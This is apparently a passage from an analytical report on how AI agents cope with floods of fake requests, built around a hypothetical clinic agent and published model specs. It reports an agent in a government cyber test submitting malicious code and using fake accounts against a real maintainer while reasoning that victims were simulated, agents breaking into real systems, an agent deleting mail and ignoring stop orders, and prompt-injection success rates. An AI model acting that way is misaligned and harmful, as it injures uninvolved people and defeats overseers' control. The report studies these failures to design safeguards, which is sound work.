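An agent that has seen hundreds of fake requests might conclude that the next message is a drill, or that nothing around it is real. Unlike an agent that only thinks the sender is lying, it may then stop caring about the consequences of its own actions. The best-studied example is a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

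UK AISI set models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

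In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, as compaction would, and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 notes stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Another model simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

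About four of the notes were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs in 25, so an explicit instruction changed its behavior where the facts alone had not.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a fictional character, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks. The replay is good evidence against that explanation, but the belief may still have played a part, because an answer to a direct question may not reflect what the model relies on while it works. The correction also seems to have worn off. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked again after each step of the runs with 16 notes, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated,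 though it had found no good evidence for this.

Mythos 5's reasons were often bad. It took a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted, although many human programmers keep one. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it had itself been released that June. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found were reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated. They think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue its task. They suspect that training rewarded this, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it. In many of the attacks by Mythos 5 and other models, the model never considered harm to real people, so it didn't need to believe that they were fake.

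The replay was simulated, so any model that suspected a simulation would have been right. This matters most for GPT-6 Astra. In a related test of 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, while Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay.

Suspecting that a situation is staged can also make a model behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it more often reasoned that someone might be testing whether it would act as intended. Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would remain if the model believed the situation was real. The same suspicion can make an agent more careless if it thinks the victims are fictional, or more careful if it thinks someone is grading it.

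In four earlier incidents, the false belief came from the operator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence of the mistake, and broke into real systems. They gave too much weight to a principal's factual claim, which the principal's authority could not make true. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, so such cases appear to be rare.

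Milder suspicion occurs in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. If the clinic's agent dismissed genuine messages at that rate, it would miss about one emergency every two years. The rate might be higher after a month of false requests, but neither figure comes from an inbox of false requests.

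The clinic's agent can act without first settling whether the inbox is a drill. Suppose it is 90% sure that the whole inbox is a drill, and a message mentions the stuck barrier, which would give the message a 9% chance of being genuine if the inbox were real. The chance of a real emergency is still 0.9%, more than four times the action threshold, and the easiest response is to ring reception. When an action could do harm, the same doubt is a reason to hold back. If there is a 10% chance that the drug store is real, the agent should guard it as if it were.

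### What a controlled test would vary

A single case can prove that a failure is possible, which is all that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set out to do. It can also suggest a mechanism, and sometimes rule one out. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody counts the agents that behaved normally, and it can't isolate a cause when several things changed at once. Chen addressed the second problem in the password games by comparing each model with a copy that had no memory, but those agents had no operator and no job.

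The UK replay offers a better pattern for finding out whether hostile prompts make an agent refuse its operator. An experimenter could take an agent with weeks of work behind it, like the imaginary one, and save it just before sending 18 prompts. The experimenter could then start many copies from that point and change four things independently:

- whether the 18 prompts are hostile or harmless, at the same length;
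- whether they arrive through the operator's account or another one, which also bears on whether operators should keep tests out of working channels;
- whether the agent's context is kept or cleared before the routine request;
- whether the notes it saved during the test are kept or removed.

These changes give 16 combinations. With 25 runs of each combination, every change could be judged by comparing 200 runs with it to 200 without it. That is enough to reliably detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 10%, but not from 1% to 5%. Each copy should also get one new hostile prompt at the end, to check whether it has recovered or only become more obedient.

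A relapse would need its own test. The passage of five hours affects a language model only if something happens in that time, such as a compaction, a scheduled task or a new session. If an agent recovered, the experimenter could trigger each of these events right away and see which one brings the refusals back. Some copies should see unrelated text in place of their earlier work, to check whether any interruption would have the same effect.

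## Rules and safeguards for agents under a flood of requests

Anthropic and OpenAI have each already published a long description of how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow it. Both documents contain rules that apply to the clinic's car-park message, in which a stranger reports a collapsed patient and asks the agent to unlock the drug store.

### One response for everyone who might be writing

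Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would work best across the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use its help to cause harm. Others are fine to grant even if most senders mean badly, because little harm can result or the benefits are large.

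Suppose 1,000 people sent the car-park message and 5 of them were really with a patient. Asking reception to look outside would help those 5 and do little harm in the other 995 cases. Opening the drug store would help almost nobody, since a bystander needs a nurse, and it would give any thief in the group access to the drugs. The agent can reach both conclusions without deciding whether this sender is lying.

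The agent still has to decide which group of messages to imagine. The genuine share is 0.5% in the whole inbox and about 17% among messages that name a patient with an appointment that day, and it may be tiny among messages that arrive during a flood. Past fakes affect the answer through this choice, so the method doesn't remove the need to estimate a base rate.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, and often to report them. That is good advice about the drug store, but it could do harm if applied to the collapse, because real emergencies are urgent too. The agent can check an urgent request faster, but it should never skip the check because of the urgency.

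The agent also cannot protect itself by doing nothing. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and that they take the risk of overcaution as seriously as the risk of harm.

### The chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then the developer, then the user, and finally guidelines that give way to context. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. OpenAI released a new version in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

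The clinic's agent fetches its mail with a tool, so an emailed instruction to "unlock the drug store" has no authority, even if it comes with a dramatic reason. OpenAI lists a claim that thousands of people will die among its examples of arguments that shouldn't sway a model. If the clinic had told the agent to act on the duty doctor's emails, an email in the doctor's name might carry some authority. In that case, the agent should ask for confirmation, because the instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects.

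OpenAI's rule on imminent danger is harder to apply. A model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm without overstepping. If a user is frightened of someone lingering outside their home, the model should tell the user to call the emergency services but should not overstep by contacting the police itself. In unclear cases, the model should wait for "sufficient signal that danger is imminent". For example, if a camera shows a cook walking away from a lit stove, the model should say nothing until black smoke appears.

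In these examples, waiting does little harm because the user can make the call and the camera keeps running. But a bystander's email may be the only signal the clinic ever gets. OpenAI doesn't give a number for "sufficient". Few people would call a 0.5% chance of a collapse sufficient, yet it is above the clinic's 0.2% threshold for acting.

Whether the agent may page a nurse depends on what the clinic has told it. Under the 2025 rules, a model must stay within the scope its user has agreed to, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. If the clinic forgot to say whether the agent may page nurses, the agent should alert someone at the clinic and ask. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.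 Inaction is right for the drug store, but if someone has really collapsed, the agent would be missing an emergency, so the clinic should state in advance what the agent may do about reports of danger.

The 2026 version puts more weight on values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. These two can conflict when a stranger reports an emergency. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

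A root rule in both the 2025 and 2026 versions requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Under this rule, an agent that suspects a drill can't justify opening the drug store by assuming the store is imaginary. The rule helps less if the agent ignores a message about a collapse because it assumes the collapse is imaginary, since ignoring a message has no side effects in the ordinary sense.

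### Training a model to rank instructions

Writing down a ranking doesn't make a model follow it, so OpenAI also trains its models on conflicts between instructions. In this kind of training, a model sees a conversation in which a lower-ranking message contradicts a higher-ranking one, and gets a reward for obeying the higher one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this can go wrong:

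- The model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, even though it understands the ranking.
- Another language model often decides the rewards, and it can misjudge a subtle conflict.
- The model may learn to refuse everything, which earns a high score for safety but makes it useless.

OpenAI's training set, IH-Challenge, avoids these problems by using very simple tasks. For example, a high-ranking message tells the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranking one is written to make it say something else. A short program can then check the answer.

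OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and compared it with the original. The score for handling conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on one internal test, and from 0.76 to 0.91 on TensorTrust, a public set of attacks. The model also became better at resisting prompt injection, although its training tasks were much simpler than real attacks. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

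The training had little effect on over-refusal outside its own tasks. On IH-Challenge, the score for avoiding needless refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but on TensorTrust it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The model also got slightly worse at ordinary conversation, with its win rate against an older model, o1, falling from 0.71 to 0.66.

A program can check whether an answer was "Yes" or "No", but not whether someone is lying on the ground in a car park. Training of this kind therefore teaches an agent whose instructions to follow without teaching it to tell whether a reported emergency is real. Canale's tests of alert-sorting models fit this limit, since false cover stories worked much better than planted commands. The training could even make an agent worse at noticing emergencies if the agent learned to ignore everything in low-ranking text, including facts. OpenAI's over-refusal scores don't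 rule this out because they measure refusals of harmless requests.

Even the ranking isn't fully reliable. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy but 97.13% of indirect ones hidden in material the model reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the clinic received 100 indirect injections a month as difficult as those in the test, about three would succeed. Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports research from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents did things their users had not authorised in 19.2% of test runs. The clinic therefore needs safeguards that work even when the model makes a mistake.

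### Confirming who sent a message and whether it is true

Sender authentication proves that a message comes from the account or device it names, for instance with a cryptographic signature. This prevents false alarms sent under a false name, such as an impostor's message that relies on the manager's good record. The clinic's faulty monitor would pass every authentication test and still send 600 false alarms a month.

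Authentication can also make an agent miss real emergencies if the agent uses it to decide whom to believe. Suppose 3 of the 5 genuine messages come from staff and registered patients with verified accounts, and 2 come from strangers. An agent that ignored unverified senders would miss two emergencies a month, at a cost of 200,000, slightly more than the clinic would waste by sending someone out for all 995 fakes. Authentication is better suited to deciding who may give orders.

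An agent can use out-of-band checks to test both the claim in a request and the authority for it, but each needs a separate call. Reception can say whether someone has collapsed, and the duty doctor can authorise opening the store. The agent should take phone numbers from the clinic's own records, since a number in the message may belong to the sender.

These calls sharply reduce false alarms, but they cause more misses when a check is slow or wrongly finds nothing. The clinic also has to decide what to do if nobody answers. At its usual base rate, and while a nurse is free, the sensible default is to send the nurse and keep the store locked.

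Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. The change puts the money at risk even if there have been no earlier fraud attempts, so the agent doesn't need a history of fraud to know when to check.

### Separate routes and limits on each sender

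A separate emergency route, such as a call button in the car park, lets people get help without competing with 995 fakes. A button on the premises is also harder to abuse from a distance than an email address. It should reduce misses overall, but it would make genuine messages rarer in the inbox. If 4 of the 5 genuine senders used the button, only 1 message in 996 (0.1%) would be genuine, which is below the action threshold. An agent without a way to check would then be right to ignore the inbox, and it would miss the one person who hadn't seen the button. If the agent could call reception to check, doing so would still be worthwhile.

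The agent can help that person without believing them. An automatic reply could tell every sender to call the emergency number if someone's life is in danger. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to point people to emergency services in such cases. Almost nothing is lost if the reply goes to a hoaxer, so the agent has no reason to stop sending it, however many hoaxes it receives.

Per-sender limits stop one source from using up everyone's time. The clinic could cap calls to reception about any one sender at 10 a month, just as it could cap each sender's influence on the base rate. But if the 10 calls have been used up, the clinic will miss a real collapse by the monitor's patient late in the month.

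Limiting calls is safer than limiting messages, because someone watching a patient get worse may write many times. The agent should keep reading messages after it reaches the limit and make an exception for new facts, such as a report that the patient has stopped breathing. It should group messages about one patient into a single case, so that a worried relative's messages don't count as a flood.

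### Reversible first steps and handing over

An agent that isn't sure can start with a step it can undo. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI favours the least disruptive approach, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. The clinic's agent could ask a nurse to stand by while reception looks outside, or move a doubtful message to a folder where staff can find it. Such steps reduce the harm from false alarms and leave time to correct a miss. However, they can't always be undone completely, because the nurse doesn't get back the ten minutes spent standing by. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's 2026 version demoted control of side effects from a root rule to a user-level one, which users can explicitly override. An operator who wants reversible steps should therefore say so, and ideally remove the tool for permanent deletion.

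Closing a message can also be irreversible if someone is dying. Instead of closing a doubtful report, the agent could set a timer and look at the report again if nobody has checked it within a few minutes or if a second report arrives.

Handing a case to a person helps most when the person can find out something the agent can't. Passing on all 1,000 messages would send staff about 33 a day, nearly all fake, and cause the same alarm fatigue that occurs in hospitals. OpenAI similarly warns that users may start to approve confirmations automatically if a model asks for them too often. If the agent passed on only the 24 messages that name a patient with an appointment, 1 in 6 would be genuine. The remaining 976 would still contain one emergency, so they need some other check.

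The handover should include the original message and say what the agent has and hasn't done. Otherwise the nurse may assume that an ambulance is on its way. If nobody accepts the case within a set time, the agent should try the next person on a list, because a page that nobody reads is a miss even if the agent has logged it as sent.

### Resetting the context without losing the rules

After an attack, an operator can clear the agent's context so that its recent refusals don't influence the next answer. This should reduce over-refusal, but it can also erase the information that one account sent all the fake requests. This kind of loss happened with Ash, which rejected a false name in one channel and then accepted it in a new one.

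A reset can also erase instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles, the agent appears to have lost the instruction to wait when it compressed a large inbox to fit its working memory. It started deleting mail, ignored Yue's messages telling it to stop, and kept going until Yue ran to the computer.

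The clinic should therefore store rules, facts and the text of the attack separately. The agent's rules belong in a file that it can read but not edit, and that the software reloads after every reset. Facts such as the base rate and each sender's record belong in a database. The clinic can then delete the attack text from the agent's context and keep a copy for investigators.

OpenAI's 2026 guidance on memory supports this separation. As Cornelißen describes it, a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. So an agent that inferred from 18 hostile prompts that "all requests need approval" could not refuse its operator on that basis.

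### Sampling the messages that the agent ignored

Random checks of ignored messages would quickly reveal a large error. If a tenth of the ignored messages were genuine, a month's sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including no genuine ones.

A small sample can't show that ignoring messages is safe, though. If n random checks find no genuine message, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. At the clinic, a year of 600 checks with no genuine message would put the limit at 0.5%, the inbox's usual base rate. Lowering it to the 0.2% action threshold would take 1,500 such checks, or two and a half years.

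The agent can learn faster if it checks a larger share of the more plausible messages it ignored. It might check 1 in 5 of those and 1 in 50 of the rest. To estimate how many emergencies it missed, it would count each one found in the plausible group as 5 and each one found in the other group as 50. Without those weights, it would overestimate the base rate.

### What screening costs

Many developers use a detector to remove prompt injections before the agent reads them. In one 2026 test, such a detector cut an agent's task success rate from 85.0% to 50.4% when there was no attack, so the agent lost about four in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. If the detector removed genuine emergencies at that rate, the clinic would miss two of its five emergencies each month.

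The clinic's losses could be larger or smaller, because its messages differ from the tasks in the test. Emergencies are a particular worry, because people in trouble write things like "send someone now", which a detector that looks for commands in incoming mail could easily mistake for an attack.

Screening does less damage if it reduces the agent's powers instead of hiding the message. A flagged message could go to a copy of the agent that can only call reception. If the message is an injection, it can cause at most a wasted call, costing 5. Someone still looks outside if the emergency is real. David C similarly advises limiting what a system can do when it reads untrusted text.

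### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed rule applies to every message in the same way, however many fakes came before it. For example, the clinic could tell its agent to call reception about every report of danger and never to open the drug store without the duty doctor's confirmation. Staff can test such a rule once and know how it will work next month.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, but they think clear rules make most sense when mistakes do great harm, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. All three conditions apply to the drug store. The tests of language models also give reason to doubt the models' judgement after a long history, since earlier refusals and saved notes can affect them in ways that Bayes' rule wouldn't justify.

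The case for a fixed rule is stronger than one might expect. Calling reception has the lowest expected loss at any probability from about 1 in 13,600 to 3.7%, a 500-fold range. For a message with no special evidence, the base rate could therefore change greatly without changing what the agent should do.

The agent gains little by learning to ignore the faulty monitor while it has plenty of calls available. Doing so would save 3,000 a month in calls and another 1,200 in responses to alarms that reception had wrongly confirmed, but one extra missed emergency every two years would cancel the saving.

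### The case for learning from history

The argument for a fixed rule fails when reception can't take all the calls. The agent then has to choose, and it needs past messages to learn which features distinguish genuine messages from false ones. In the earlier example, ranking messages by a single feature cut the clinic's monthly cost by about three-quarters.

Fixed rules also go out of date. If curl had adopted a rule in 2025 to reject AI-written reports, the rule would have been wrong by 2026, but an agent that kept checking some of those reports would have noticed the change. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that rules often don't cover the situations that arise and can do harm when people follow them rigidly.

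They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule could affect how it sees itself. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A model trained to dismiss unverified emergencies might generalise in a similar way. The risk is lower for a clinic that puts the rule in a prompt or an ordinary program, because this doesn't retrain the model.

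### Combining the two

The published proposals mostly combine the approaches. Askell and colleagues want good judgement within a small set of firm rules. In Canale's system, a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts to analysts regardless of the model's assessment. OpenAI suggests recording an agent's scope in a structured form that software can enforce, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and a time when the agent must stop.

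For the clinic, a combination could fix which actions are possible and let history decide where to spend attention.

| Decision | Fixed in advance | Learned from past messages |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the drug store | Only after a call to the duty doctor's usual number | Nothing |
| Replying to reports of danger | Every sender gets the emergency number | Nothing |
| Calling reception | At least 50 calls a month go to randomly chosen messages | The order of the other calls |
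| Judging a sender | No record, good or bad, removes the checks on dangerous actions | How likely the sender's next claim is to be true |
| Passing cases to staff | Any report of many casualties | Which other reports are worth a person's time |

Under this arrangement, a flood can push a genuine message down the queue, but it can't open the store or stop the random checks. During a large flood, some emergencies at the clinic will still wait too long. Extra staff or a working call button would reduce those delays more than a better estimate of the base rate would.

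Someone other than the agent should also revise the fixed column when the clinic changes. An agent that can edit its own rules, as OpenClaw agents can, may make a permanent rule in response to one bad week. It can still propose a change and show staff the records behind it.
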